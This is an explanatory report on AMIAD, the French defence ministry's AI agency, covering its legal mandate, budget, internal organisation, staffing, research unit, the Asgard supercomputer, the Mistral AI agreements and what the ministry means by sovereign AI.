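# AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency: its mandate for sovereign and trusted AI, and its organisation

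## What is AMIAD, and what is it charged with doing?

The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) is the French defence ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. It builds AI systems for the armed forces, orders others from companies, and gives the ministry expert advice on both. It opened on 1 May 2024, reports directly to the minister of the armed forces, and has its main site at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany. Bertrand Rondepierre, its first director, came to the post from Google DeepMind.

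AMIAD belongs to a ministry with several centres of power. The army, the navy and the air and space force serve under the chief of the defence staff. The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) buys weapons and runs the armament programmes. The Secrétariat général pour l'administration (SGA) handles matters such as finance, staff and property. Before 2024, several parts of the ministry had their own AI projects, and a coordination cell in the ministry's innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), tracked them. AMIAD has taken over that cell's work.

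AMIAD is legally a *service à compétence nationale*, a state service with a nationwide remit and no legal personality, so the French state is the party to any contract its director signs. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle* (2024), the director accounts for his work to an executive committee, chaired by the minister, that defines the ministry's AI strategy. Its members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA. AMIAD therefore has political backing, which Rondepierre considers necessary, but is not independent of the minister.

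### Origins

French defence AI policy goes back to 2018, when the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI to the government. The national strategy that followed made defence one of four priority fields, alongside health, transport and the environment. Rondepierre, who contributed to the report's defence chapter, told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee on 29 January 2025 that companies had dismissed AI as a key subject before the report. He said that public and private decision-makers then began to take it seriously, and money went into research institutes (*Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025).

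The ministry's own task force published *L’intelligence artificielle au service de la défense* in September 2019. One of its headings was the move to industrial scale, which the ministry struggled to make. The best-known example is ARTEMIS.IA, a platform for storing and processing defence data in bulk. At the 2025 hearing, the deputy Édouard Bénard complained that the programme, run by the companies Thales and Atos, had still produced no concrete results. Rondepierre accepted the blame, saying that he had designed it in 2015, when the technology was probably not mature enough, and that he had been right a little too early. Anne Le Hénanff, the deputy who wrote an October 2024 budget opinion on defence AI for the Assemblée nationale, noted that parts of the ministry had meanwhile started projects that might duplicate it.

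Rondepierre found about 400 AI use cases when he took office in early 2024. The Ministère des Armées' *L'IA enjeux de défense*, a press pack for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gives a similar figure, which covers everything from simple ideas to industrial products the forces already have. The count therefore measures interest more than use. Rondepierre believed that the ministry had to get AI into the field faster and that it created AMIAD to do so.

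Le Hénanff attributed the timing to ChatGPT, whose success she compared to an electric shock. The minister set out a new AI strategy in an instruction of 18 January 2024 and unveiled it on 8 March, according to the defence ethics committee's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. The strategy has three pillars, including AMIAD itself and a network of 15 data and AI centres across the ministry (Ministère des Armées, 2024).

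In *Ordre du jour*, the minister, Sébastien Lecornu (2024), told the École polytechnique, a military engineering school near Paris, that he had decided to create AMIAD. He compared the decision to the founding in 1945 of the atomic energy commission, which gave France its own nuclear research and later its bomb. The comparison makes clear his political intent that France should master the technology itself, but it is weaker as a description of the technology. Rondepierre gave the reason at his hearing when he said that nuclear weapons demand command of a complex technology before anyone can begin, whereas anyone can now run powerful algorithms on a home computer. The atomic energy commission could build up a capability that few others had, while much of AMIAD's work consists of bringing into the forces a technology that civilian companies lead.

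### The missions

The legal source of AMIAD's missions is decree 2024-376 of 23 April 2024, which appeared in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, two days later. The instruction that Rondepierre signed in September 2024 refers back to the decree for the missions and deals mainly with organisation. Le Hénanff set out the missions for her fellow deputies under six heads. The list below follows her wording, which is not necessarily the decree's. AMIAD is to:

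1. carry out the ministry's AI policy;
2. steer and run the ministry's AI projects;
3. act as the ministry's technical authority on AI;
4. promote defence AI, inside the ministry and outside it;
5. conduct and coordinate academic research on AI;
6. set up partnerships with public and private bodies.

The director's formal role as "technical authority" is to give the ministry's expert opinion on defence AI, for instance when the DGA is preparing to buy a system. Under the instruction, AMIAD's technical sub-director prepares these opinions and the director issues them. The instruction does not give the director a veto. AMIAD's engineers can also examine what other people have built.

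It is less clear how far AMIAD can steer the ministry's other services. Le Hénanff called it the pilot of the ministry's AI policy, but said it would bring the services' efforts together, as the AID does for innovation in general, without standing above them or dictating their choices. That is hard to reconcile with her recommendation that AMIAD have strong powers, which she made because she feared creating one more agency without any. An agency that cannot overrule the army or the DGA has to coordinate them by persuasion and by knowing more than they do. The instruction fits this approach, since it has AMIAD's staff map the ministry's AI projects and call the services together every quarter to keep the work coherent.

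In the slides for its *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), a conference day held at La Rochelle that July, AMIAD describes its mission as speeding up the use of AI in operations and in administration. The slides also give a shorter version, "put AI into production", which in software means running it for real users instead of in trials.

### Three classes of use, three ways of working

Rondepierre sorts the ministry's uses of AI into three classes. The first, *IA organique*, covers the paperwork that the ministry has like any other organisation. One example is GenIAl.intradef, a generative AI platform for the ministry's staff. The second, *IA en temps réfléchi* (roughly "AI with time to think"), helps officers make sense of data and intelligence from the field, and plan and conduct operations, including their logistics. The third, embedded AI, runs inside critical real-time systems such as missiles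 and avionics. Rondepierre's example is a gun with an aiming aid against drones, which the army had shown during an exercise on the Larzac plateau.

More recent examples fall into much the same classes. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical sub-director Alain Droniou, mentions drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and a robot unit called Pendragon. The classes differ in how long a person has to catch a mistake. An official can reread a draft contract the next morning, while a gunner following a drone has seconds at best.

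Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD had delivered a ministerial chatbot in 2024. When the Ministère des Armées announced GenIAl.intradef about a year after the strategy, it credited the development to the SGA's centre for data and AI, and named AMIAD among several bodies that had helped bring the platform into service. GenIAl.intradef may well be the chatbot Rondepierre described. If so, "delivered" meant that AMIAD had helped deploy it, which is within the agency's mandate but is a smaller role than building it.

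AMIAD can make a product itself, have others make it, or make it with others. Rondepierre calls these options *faire*, *faire faire* and *faire avec*.

- **Make.** AMIAD's own engineers build the product. This reverses decades in which the ministry mostly bought its expertise outside, and Rondepierre regards it as indispensable for the most sensitive uses, above all nuclear deterrence.
- **Have made.** A company builds it. AMIAD has a partnership with the French AI company Mistral AI, and since June 2026 defence AI has counted as an essential security interest, a status that opens exceptional purchasing procedures.
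- **Make with.** AMIAD and its partners work together, because the ministry's data are confidential and cannot circulate freely. A supplier cannot simply take the data away and come back with a finished model.

Rondepierre chooses between the first two on commercial grounds. He told the Assemblée nationale that he has no reason to use his own teams if industry can supply the right quality at the right price and on time. He also wants his suppliers to remain civilian companies with other customers, because specialising in defence would take them away from the business that made them good. In-house work is therefore partly a fallback for cases where the market fails or the state will not let anyone else do the work.

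### Limits of the remit

AMIAD's engineers build tools, such as those that detect fake images and influence campaigns, for use by the armed forces, chiefly the cyber defence command. AMIAD does not conduct operations itself, as Rondepierre has stated explicitly.

The defence ethics committee, not AMIAD, writes the ministry's advice on AI ethics. At the minister's request, the committee drew up nine principles and twelve recommendations on military AI. Rondepierre described his own part as giving a collective discussion technical means. However, the Ministère des Armées instruction provides for a legal and ethics cell inside AMIAD. Together with the legal affairs directorate, this cell leads discussion of both subjects within the ministry.

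When the deputy Aurélien Saintoul asked whether AMIAD advised the foreign minister on "killer robots", Rondepierre answered that it gives an expert view when ministries ask for one, but that others negotiate international arms rules. He added that he was not consulted on European defence policy. In November 2026 the ministry announced an international centre for defence AI in Rennes, due to open in summer 2027. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026), the centre will work on common ways for allies to evaluate and deploy AI but will not develop AI services for the forces, which in France remains AMIAD's job.

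### The money

AMIAD's running budget for 2025 was about 2 million euros, according to Le Hénanff. The 2 billion euros usually mentioned with the agency is the ministry's whole effort on AI and data, which Le Hénanff put at nearly that amount for 2024 to 2030, including buildings, computers, processors and data work as well as AMIAD itself. Rondepierre spoke of 1.8 billion. Spread evenly over seven years, 2 billion comes to a little under 290 million a year.

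The comparison exaggerates the gap, because 2 million euros cannot pay the 200 people AMIAD planned to employ that year, let alone fund its projects. Other budget lines must cover those costs. The ministry also announced a 15-million-euro investment when Lecornu opened AMIAD's research unit in March 2025 (Ministère des Armées, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle*, 2025). Even so, the director does not control most of the 2 billion.

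Rondepierre said the ministry could have moved all the AI credits to AMIAD but decided against it, so many programmes stayed with the DGA under their usual managers. The combat drone is one of them. The deputy Frank Giletti asked him what share of the 700 million euros in commitments for that drone in 2025 would pay for AI. Rondepierre did not give a figure and replied that he did not run the programme.

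There is a practical case for the arrangement. AI in an aircraft or a submarine is one component of a much larger machine, and fitting it takes an AI company, the prime contractor that knows the machine, and the state. Funding the AI separately would not change that. But the arrangement leaves AMIAD dependent on the DGA and its contractors to allow its software into these systems, and Rondepierre acknowledged that he sometimes met reluctance. In the autumn of 2026 the DGA began rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures that can take AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), which suggests that existing contracts did not reliably allow this.

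The annual budgets give little indication of how much AMIAD receives. For 2026, a Sénat budget report put defence credits at 66.7 billion euros, an increase of 6.78 billion. Within that, another Sénat report counted 1.4 billion in payments for defence innovation, which covers AI as well as fields such as quantum technology and hypersonics. Le Hénanff had already complained that the ministry split its AI research money in the 2025 budget among several budget objectives, which made the total hard to judge. A 2026 amendment by the deputy Cormier-Bouligeon would have reserved 500 million euros for AI in military command between 2026 and 2030, but within the same overall 2 billion.

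The wider budget is growing fast. In July 2026 Parliament approved a plan that takes military spending to 436 billion euros by 2030 (Boursorama, *Budget des Armées*, 2026). Two billion is less than half of one percent of that. In October the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, warned that without a budget by the end of the year, defence spending in 2027 would stay at its 2026 level, 6.5 billion euros below plan. In December the Senate adopted a 6.4 billion euro rise in defence credits for 2027 (Vignal, *DGSE renforcée, munitions, A400M, IA, première unité robotique*, 2026). That vote covers only the defence part of the finance bill, and the increase depends on the whole bill becoming law.

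## How is the agency organised, and who works where?

AMIAD's management and engineers are at Bruz, and its researchers are at Palaiseau, south of Paris. It also has a small office at Balard, the ministry's Paris headquarters. The fullest public account of its structure is the Ministère des Armées instruction of 4 September 2024, which sets out how the agency should work. Evidence of how it works in practice comes mostly from Rondepierre's hearing in January 2025 and later ministry announcements.

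### The minister, the director and the management committee

The permanent members of the minister's executive committee include the chief of the defence staff, the head of the DGA, the secretary-general for administration and the director-general for digital affairs. The agency's director therefore accounts for his results in front of the people whose services he has to coordinate. The ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, receives advance notice of each meeting and may send a representative.

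He has authority over the agency's staff, signs defence contracts, chairs the commissions that examine them, and is responsible for AMIAD's own budget unit. He can also create, change or abolish support cells himself, so the lower levels of the organisation chart can change without a new regulation.

A management committee of the director, the deputy director and the heads of the five sub-directorates collectively sets the agency's objectives. The deputy runs the agency from day to day and, by default, is also the *adjoint forces*, the officer who heads the sub-directorate for products and use cases. One person thus has the closest contact with the armed forces' needs and the most control over daily work. The head of research does not automatically have a seat on the committee.

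### Five sub-directorates and a research unit

| Unit | Main work | Who works there |
|---|---|---|
| Products and use cases | Gathers needs from the armed forces and other services, proposes priorities, checks that products suit their users | Product leads, and the cell that coordinates AI projects across the ministry |
| Project management | Runs projects from design to deployment, including the work of subcontractors | Project leads, and a quality and certification cell |
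| Technical | Supplies specialists to projects, prepares expert opinions, builds the agency's own computer systems | AI engineers in four departments, developers, data and infrastructure engineers, security experts |
| Anticipation | Follows new technology, updates the agency's roadmap, represents it in the ministry's digital governance | Staff with support from the Paris office |
| General secretariat | Handles finance, purchasing, personnel, legal advice, communication, training and partnerships | Support cells and a partnerships cell |
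| Research unit | Directs and carries out research on defence AI | Researchers, engineers and doctoral students |

The ministry also uses the term "technical pole" for three of the sub-directorates: products and use cases, project management, and technical. Together they make or commission AI products, advise on armament programmes, and label or certify defence AI. The pole is not a seventh unit and has no head of its own. Each of the three sub-directors keeps authority over his own staff.

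It is unclear whether the ministry has formally amended the instruction, but much of the structure was still in place in 2026. Thierry interviewed Droniou, the technical sub-director, at the end of October. *Innovation* (2026), on the website of AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, reproduces a ministry text that describes the same project teams and the same split between Bruz and Palaiseau.

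Other provisions are out of date. The instruction gives the director-general for digital affairs a seat on the executive committee, and makes the anticipation sub-directorate responsible for relations with the DIRISI, the directorate that runs the forces' networks. In September 2025, a new digital commissariat took over the work of both the directorate-general and the DIRISI. The commissioner presumably now holds the director-general's seat.

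### How a request becomes a product

Suppose the navy wants software that sorts underwater recordings. The instruction gives each step to someone without setting out the whole sequence as a procedure. Put in order, the duties would run roughly as follows:

1. A product lead works with the navy to define the need and a product that could meet it. The coordination cell, which maps AI projects across the ministry, can check whether another service has already started something similar.
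2. The technical sub-director assigns specialists. For this request they might be an AI engineer who works on sound, a data engineer to put the recordings in order, a developer and a security expert.
3. A project lead coordinates them, along with any outside supplier, and watches deadlines, quality and risks. The head of project management reports on progress to the management committee.
4. The quality cell checks the product before AMIAD delivers it, and the project management sub-directorate organises its deployment.
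5. The products and use cases sub-directorate helps the navy adopt the software and arranges its maintenance, security updates and later improvements.

The specialists come from "skill pools", groups of people with the same professional profile, graded by ability. Engineers belong to a pool permanently and join projects temporarily. This suits a small agency because a scarce specialist can work on several projects in turn and share what they learned with colleagues. But project leads depend on engineers who answer to a different sub-director. If two urgent projects need the same person, the technical sub-director or the management committee has to decide who gets them.

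Rondepierre wants as little distance as possible between a system's designers and its future users. He told the Assemblée nationale that AMIAD worked closely with the army's technical section, which helps define and test army equipment, and that some of his experts had gone to sea on the frigate *Forbin*. Both examples fit the role the instruction gives product leads, but they do not show how long a typical request takes or how many requests reach the last step.

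### Bruz

AMIAD shares the Bruz site with DGA Maîtrise de l'information (DGA-MI), the DGA's technical centre for information systems, cyber security and electronic warfare. Under the instruction, DGA-MI recruits and manages personnel for AMIAD, alongside the agency's own human resources cell, and AMIAD's chief of staff deals with it over site security and daily services. The wider DGA is the main employer AMIAD deals with on personnel matters, and it makes some purchases for the agency.

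These arrangements let AMIAD start hiring before it had a full administration. They also mean that it relies on the DGA for much of its day-to-day running, although it reports directly to the minister and not through the DGA. Rondepierre began his career at the DGA, which may make this easier. He told deputies that the site helped recruitment because its existing facilities let AMIAD offer engineers something distinctive.

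The neighbours at Bruz also matter for the technical work, because the engineers who write software for autonomous drones share the site with specialists in jamming. Rondepierre had argued before deputies that near-constant jamming in Ukraine made autonomy necessary in military drones, since a drone that loses its radio link must manage without a pilot. The Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) sets out the programme for a press visit in June 2026, which included DGA-MI's work on cyber defence, its measurements of missile seeker performance, and its electronic warfare centre. The centre had equipment, bought through a faster procedure, for training troops under jamming like that in Ukraine and the Middle East.

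The ministry's communiqué, reproduced in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), confirms that Vautrin opened a new AMIAD building there on 19 June 2026. The building's name appears in the programme as Alice Rocque, probably a misspelling of Alice Recoque, a French computer pioneer. AMIAD also has an enclosure at Bruz, the *volière* ("aviary"), where its teams can test drones safely. The demonstrations planned there for the minister included automated identification and firing, the pursuit of a flying drone, and a system that detects targets by sound, all for the Pendragon robot unit.

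### Palaiseau and the research unit

Lecornu opened the research unit on 4 March 2025 in the X-Novation Center, on the École polytechnique campus. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration du pôle recherche de l'AMIAD par Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (2025) gives the aims as developing defence AI, interesting young people in it, and giving the ministry a place in the wider world of AI research. According to the ministry, the 15 million euros he announced that day were for a separate building, a defence institute meant to link the ministry with the school. The sum should therefore not be counted as the research unit's budget.

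The unit's head reports to AMIAD's director, but the anticipation sub-director coordinates the head's work and checks that the unit's research and partnerships fit the agency's longer-term plans. Rondepierre described the unit's work as fundamental research aimed at scientific papers, while Bruz concentrates on products.

The research unit employs its own engineers, researchers and doctoral students. It can also host mixed teams with the atomic energy commission (CEA), the national research centre (CNRS) and Inria, the national institute for digital research, and can provide outside laboratories with money, computing time and access to operational data. The defence innovation agency helps fund the work, including doctoral theses. Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD had already hired doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and that it wanted to work with existing institutes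 rather than create a rival to them.

AMIAD's strongest attraction for a university researcher is probably its data. The research unit may use defence data, subject to security rules. It may also use the ministry's computers, which since September 2025 have included a classified machine at Suresnes, near Paris. But the more sensitive the data, the less a researcher may be able to publish. The instruction allows publication when security permits and encourages the unit to present its work at international conferences. Doctoral students depend on published papers for their careers, so the security condition may decide whether a subject is worth taking on.

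On 18 February 2026 AMIAD added a more permanent partnership, signing an agreement with ENSTA, an engineering school, to create LARIAD, a joint laboratory for robotics and defence AI. According to *Ministère des Armées*, an article on the French defence site Theatrum Belli, the laboratory covers robots and drones and lets AMIAD's researchers share technology and resources with U2IS, ENSTA's computing and systems engineering unit. It also gives AMIAD an academic partner for work close to Pendragon.

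### Staff, recruitment and pay

AMIAD's first staff were about fifty experts who joined from existing ministry teams, starting in September 2024. On 1 January 2025 it had 105 people at Bruz, and Rondepierre expected 115 within months, including contracts still to come. ActuIA's trade press report *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* put the total at about 100 when the research unit opened that March.

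AMIAD's target is 300 people by the end of 2026, which is probably the total workforce rather than the number of new recruits. The ministry text of March 2026 refers to recruiting 300 people, but Rondepierre wanted military personnel to make up 10% of the staff and put that at about thirty people. Going from 105 to 300 in two years means a net gain of about eight people a month. AMIAD had hired fifty to sixty experts by January 2025, or six or seven a month since its creation, before allowing for departures. The March 2026 text doesn't give the number already in post, so it is unclear how close AMIAD is to the target.

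Technical posts account for 75% of hiring. For its military staff, Rondepierre wants officers with experience of operations, not computer specialists, to spend two or three years at AMIAD and then return to the forces. These officers bring knowledge of military work to the engineers, and the forces gain future commanders who understand what AI can do.

The agency employs civil servants, military personnel and civilians on contract. Rondepierre relies heavily on contracts because, he said, the civil service has few AI specialists. AMIAD sets their pay using reference scales from the Dinum, the French state's central digital directorate. These scales allow it to pay somewhat more than ordinary public salaries, but not enough to match private companies. Rondepierre maintained that salary was no longer an obstacle to hiring.

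Two job advertisements confirm that the rule applies in practice. The Ministère des Armées' *Ingénieur IA F/H* offered a permanent contract at Bruz from September 2026 to an engineer with five to ten years' experience. The ministry's *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation F/H* was for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and was open to beginners. Both posts follow the Dinum scale, allow some remote work and carry special clearance requirements. Neither advertisement gives a salary in euros, so outsiders cannot use them to test Rondepierre's claim.

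He told deputies that surprisingly many candidates had come forward with little advertising, some hoping to serve their country for a few years. He also expected many to leave later for large companies, and accepted this as part of a healthy French and European industry. The agency will still have to keep enough experienced people to maintain what they build.

### The ministry's other AI centres

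The armed forces and other services have their own data and AI centres. AMIAD, with 300 people, could not supply every office and regiment, and the ministry did not intend it to. Its project management sub-directorate signs agreements with the centres on joint projects. Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that he had tried to avoid taking over their work. He said AMIAD handles matters that concern the whole ministry, such as infrastructure and security approvals, and the services turn to it when a problem is especially hard.

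GenIAl.intradef fits that division. The general secretariat's centre built it for the administrative work the secretariat knows best, and AMIAD could help bring it into service without building it.

Data make the division harder to maintain. Each service holds its own data, and Rondepierre said the ministry still managed secrecy much as it had managed paper files in safes. A system that combines intelligence with logistics needs data from separate stores at different classification levels. Finding technical ways to combine these data was his main challenge for 2025, and he warned that the rules might have to change too. A local centre can do a lot with its own data, but it lacks the authority and overview to solve that problem for the ministry.

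The March 2026 text gives AMIAD supervision and coordination of all the ministry's defence AI projects, a larger role than Rondepierre described. He called his dealings with the services a balancing act that worked well for the time being. That description is closer to the coordinating role the instruction gives the agency.

### The digital commissariat

The ministry's plan to bring its digital services together could change AMIAD's position more than any revision of the instruction. Lecornu announced the Commissariat au numérique de défense (CND, defence digital commissariat) in December 2024. At Rondepierre's hearing the following month, Le Hénanff welcomed the attempt to simplify a many-layered organisation but feared it would make responsibility for AI policy less clear. She asked how much autonomy AMIAD would keep, given that it reported directly to the minister.

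Rondepierre, who said he was spending much of his time on the reform, replied that AMIAD would join the commissariat once it had grown, and that the ministry could begin to consider a merger from the end of 2026. He expected to stay under the minister. AMIAD had to deal with hosting and infrastructure because nobody else supplied what it needed. He thought a single digital operator could take over that work and free his engineers to concentrate on AI.

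The Ministère des Armées' *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) then set a firmer timetable, with the CND opening on 1 September 2025 under General Erwan Rolland, directly below the minister, and AMIAD joining it in 2026. The CND took over the missions and resources of the directorate-general for digital affairs, the DIRISI and the defence digital agency. An Assemblée nationale report on the 2026 budget put the CND's funding at nearly 1.3 billion euros, partly from transfers within the ministry, so AMIAD would be a small part of it.

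The merger has also worried staff. The CGT (2025), a trade union, passed on their concerns to the commissariat's managers and complained about a rushed timetable. The minister had promised no job losses, and managers had said that staff of the three merged bodies would stay at their sites, mostly in the same jobs. The managers' assurance did not mention AMIAD's staff, who might want the same guarantee before a transfer.

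With a few weeks of 2026 left, it was unclear whether AMIAD had joined the commissariat. It still reported directly to the minister according to the ministry text of March 2026. La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) still described Rondepierre as head of the agency that October, but he could keep that post inside the commissariat. Le Hénanff had become minister delegate for AI and digital affairs by September 2026, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*.

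Her question and Rondepierre's answer are partly compatible. AMIAD could hand its servers and networks to the commissariat with little effect on its mission. It would lose more if its director had to go through the commissioner to reach the minister, or gave up his power to sign contracts and issue expert opinions. The 2024 decree places AMIAD under the minister, so a full transfer of authority would presumably require a new legal text.

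## What does "sovereign" mean, and how far does France achieve it?

The ministry calls AI "sovereign" if the French state can design it, run it and keep it running itself, and knows and accepts any remaining dependence on outsiders. This does not require making everything in France, which AMIAD's director called unrealistic in the Ministère des Armées interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*. He wanted France to start by mastering existing technologies, so that it could do the work itself if it lost access to them. In its communiqué of 19 June 2026, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, the ministry similarly says that it must control the dependencies it accepts.

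Other official texts set a higher standard. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* (2024), AMIAD's mission is to master AI so that France does not depend on other powers. A provisional text of the law updating the military spending plan, on the Assemblée nationale's website, takes a middle position, favouring national industry and sovereign supply chains "whenever possible". Officials can therefore call a system sovereign in a weaker sense than listeners assume. The full name of the ministry's classified supercomputer, Asgard, includes the word "sovereign" (*Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*), although an American company helped supply it and it depends on American chips.

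The ministry does not appear to have published a doctrine called "IA souveraine et de confiance" (sovereign and trusted AI). The phrase is better understood as a label for ideas from several sources. The idea of sovereignty comes from the 2024 strategy, Rondepierre's statements and the June 2026 communiqué, and that of trust from the ministry's work on ethics and reliability. Rondepierre told deputies that the ministry had a doctrine, but he was talking about ethics and gave no title. Without a published doctrine, outsiders have no official test of whether a system is sovereign.

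### The case for in-house skill

Some data are too sensitive to leave the ministry. The navy's acoustic analysts use AI to sort underwater recordings, and the ministry reported early time savings of nearly 98% in a 2024 article. Their centre's annual data collection grew from one terabyte in 2020 to about ten in 2024–2025, and may reach a hundred by 2040. An adversary could presumably learn from these recordings what French sensors can detect, so the ministry has good reason to keep them on its own machines and have its own cleared engineers work on them.

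Apart from secret data and nuclear deterrence, Rondepierre worries that open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt, could become unavailable. At his Assemblée nationale hearing in January 2025, he said AMIAD had to be able to work alone if that happened. The ministry could still run a copy it had already downloaded, but the copy would become outdated, and AMIAD would have to improve or replace it itself. In-house engineers can also audit the outside models the ministry uses.

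He acknowledged that France had not reached this point. The ministry still had to rely on partnerships and on technologies that foreign private companies controlled. Changing that would require computing power to train models, as well as skilled staff. He said that retraining a large language model for defence in a more or less reasonable time would take the whole of the "current" computer. He was speaking some months before Asgard opened and may have meant either that machine, then on order, or an older one.

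### One system, layer by layer

Suppose that AMIAD adapts a Mistral AI language model for planning naval missions, one of the uses that Thierry lists, gives it access to secret data and runs it on Asgard. The use of Asgard is an assumption, but it lets the example include most of the dependencies that matter.

| Layer | Who controls it | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, an American company, designs and sells them | Installed chips still work, but spares, support and the next machine become hard to get |
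| Computer | The ministry controls access; the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French operator Orange supply the machine | Cleared French technicians can maintain it while parts last |
| Language model | Mistral AI develops it | The ministry can keep using a copy on its own machines if the licence allows, but gets no new versions |
| Data | The ministry | No supplier can take them away, though one service may not share them with another |
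| Integration | Usually the contractor that built the ship or command system | AMIAD may lack the documentation or access it needs to change anything |

France is weakest on chips. Rondepierre told deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and that the ministry had to buy them through its contract partners. The finance ministry and the president's office were handling the matter, which he said was far beyond his remit. If a French or European company offered an alternative, AMIAD would still have to work out how to use it, because AI software is closely tied to the chips it runs on.

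A French-built computer can still depend on American chips. In 2024 Eviden, the computing business of the French group Atos, delivered an extension to the machine on which the CEA runs its nuclear weapons simulations. The extension has 477 computing nodes based on Nvidia chips, according to insideHPC (2024), so even the nuclear deterrent, the ministry's model of independence, relies partly on American processors. Eviden is also due to build Alice Recoque, a large European research computer. According to the CEA, it will use accelerators from AMD, another American company, alongside a processor from the European designer SiPearl.

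### Asgard

The Ministère des Armées awarded the Asgard contract to HPE and Orange in October 2024. It chose a site at Mont-Valérien, in Suresnes, with delivery planned for autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year. The ministry said the machine would have no internet connection and that French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. These rules keep secret data on French soil and make it much harder for a supplier to interfere from abroad.

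Ten days before the announcement, a deputy objected to the choice at a hearing of the armed forces minister at the Assemblée nationale (2024), asking whether a mostly American bid would harm French sovereignty when the state was trying to buy the strategic assets of Atos. The objection has some force, because a French builder would have kept more assembly and repair knowledge in France. But Atos would probably have used American accelerators too, judging by Eviden's other computers.

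The minister opened the Asgard supercomputer in early September 2025 (OECD, *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer*, 2025). It is unclear whether Asgard was fully operational by the end of that year, as planned, or how much of its capacity the armed forces now use. The ministry also intended it for other ministries and defence companies. The minister said the companies could bring their own data "without fear of espionage".

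The American defence department combines its own computing centres with classified cloud services from private companies. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* contrasts that flexible model with France's decision to concentrate its capacity at one controlled site. Concentration makes secrecy easier, but AMIAD cannot rent more capacity at short notice if several teams need the machine at once, and the ministry is vulnerable if the site fails.

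Age is a more predictable problem. Rondepierre warned deputies that Asgard would be obsolete within a few years and that the ministry had to plan its replacement. The ministry has an industrial plan for later supercomputers, which the DGA leads with AMIAD, the CEA's military division, the foreign intelligence service and the directorate that then ran the forces' networks. It may include research on new computer designs, a joint research chair and support for innovation. The plan does not guarantee that a European chip will be ready in time for Asgard's successor.

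### The Mistral AI agreements

Rondepierre described a partnership with Mistral AI in January 2025. ActuIA reported that the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 4 March, at the opening of AMIAD's research unit. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together, not an order for products.

A more substantial agreement followed. According to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, the ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January 2026. The armed forces can use it, as can public bodies under the ministry's authority, including the CEA, the aerospace research centre ONERA and the navy's hydrographic and oceanographic service. The article lists general-purpose models, assistants, document-processing tools and custom agents among the products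 covered. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value, and outsiders cannot tell from its length and list of possible users how much anyone has ordered.

AMIAD steers the agreement, which probably means it sets priorities between users, advises them on what to order and keeps two services from paying for the same work.

It is less clear where the models run. Mistral offers versions for a customer's own servers and for a private cloud, which may be in someone else's data centre. Where the models run affects sovereignty more than the word "French" in the announcements does. On the ministry's own machines, AMIAD can control who sees the data and when the model changes. If the private cloud is in someone else's data centre, AMIAD also has to trust the operator.

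*Army Recognition* argues that a French supplier protects the ministry from American laws on cloud services and data that apply beyond the United States. This is a good argument for a model in a cloud, but a weaker one for a model on a machine cut off from the internet, where neither Mistral nor a foreign developer could read the data. Mistral's nationality still matters there because foreign governments have less power to cut off updates, and because it may be easier to find engineers who can obtain French clearance.

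Rondepierre gave more practical reasons for choosing Mistral. The company had French roots and an international reputation, and AMIAD could benefit from its expertise. In return, Mistral gained a demanding customer and experience with unusual material, such as satellite and hyperspectral images (which record many wavelengths of light). Even a fair exchange can leave the ministry dependent on the company. The framework should expire around the end of 2028, and it is unclear from public accounts whether the ministry could then keep using the models it had adapted.

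### Defence AI as an essential security interest

At the opening of AMIAD's new building on 19 June 2026, Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest, which she said put it on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The new status allows "exceptional" purchasing procedures under European law. According to the communiqué, normal public purchasing often fails to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers.

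The communiqué does not name the legal provision, but it is probably Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which has very similar wording. That article lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. A ministry that can rely on it may choose a supplier without opening the contract to bidders across the EU. But the EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception strictly and expects a government to show that it needs the exception. Vautrin's declaration strengthens the ministry's case but may not settle it for every contract.

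Vautrin said the procedure would cut delays from months to weeks "when necessary" and bring in start-ups faster, but she did not say which stages would become shorter. Even if the ministry chooses suppliers faster, start-ups may still have to wait for staff clearances, access to data and security approval. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision. According to the communiqué, it would introduce new arrangements over the following months to speed up purchases and defend the ministry's particular interests.

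The decision covers only part of AMIAD's work. The communiqué defines defence AI as AI built into systems that allow "the use or suppression of force". This includes a targeting aid on a gun but not a chatbot that drafts office letters. The naval planning assistant is harder to classify, because it helps officers prepare an operation but doesn't control a weapon. Vautrin's list of benefits was broader than the definition and included intelligence, cyber security and the conduct of operations. The ministry may have to decide such cases one by one, and a losing bidder would have reason to challenge a broad interpretation.

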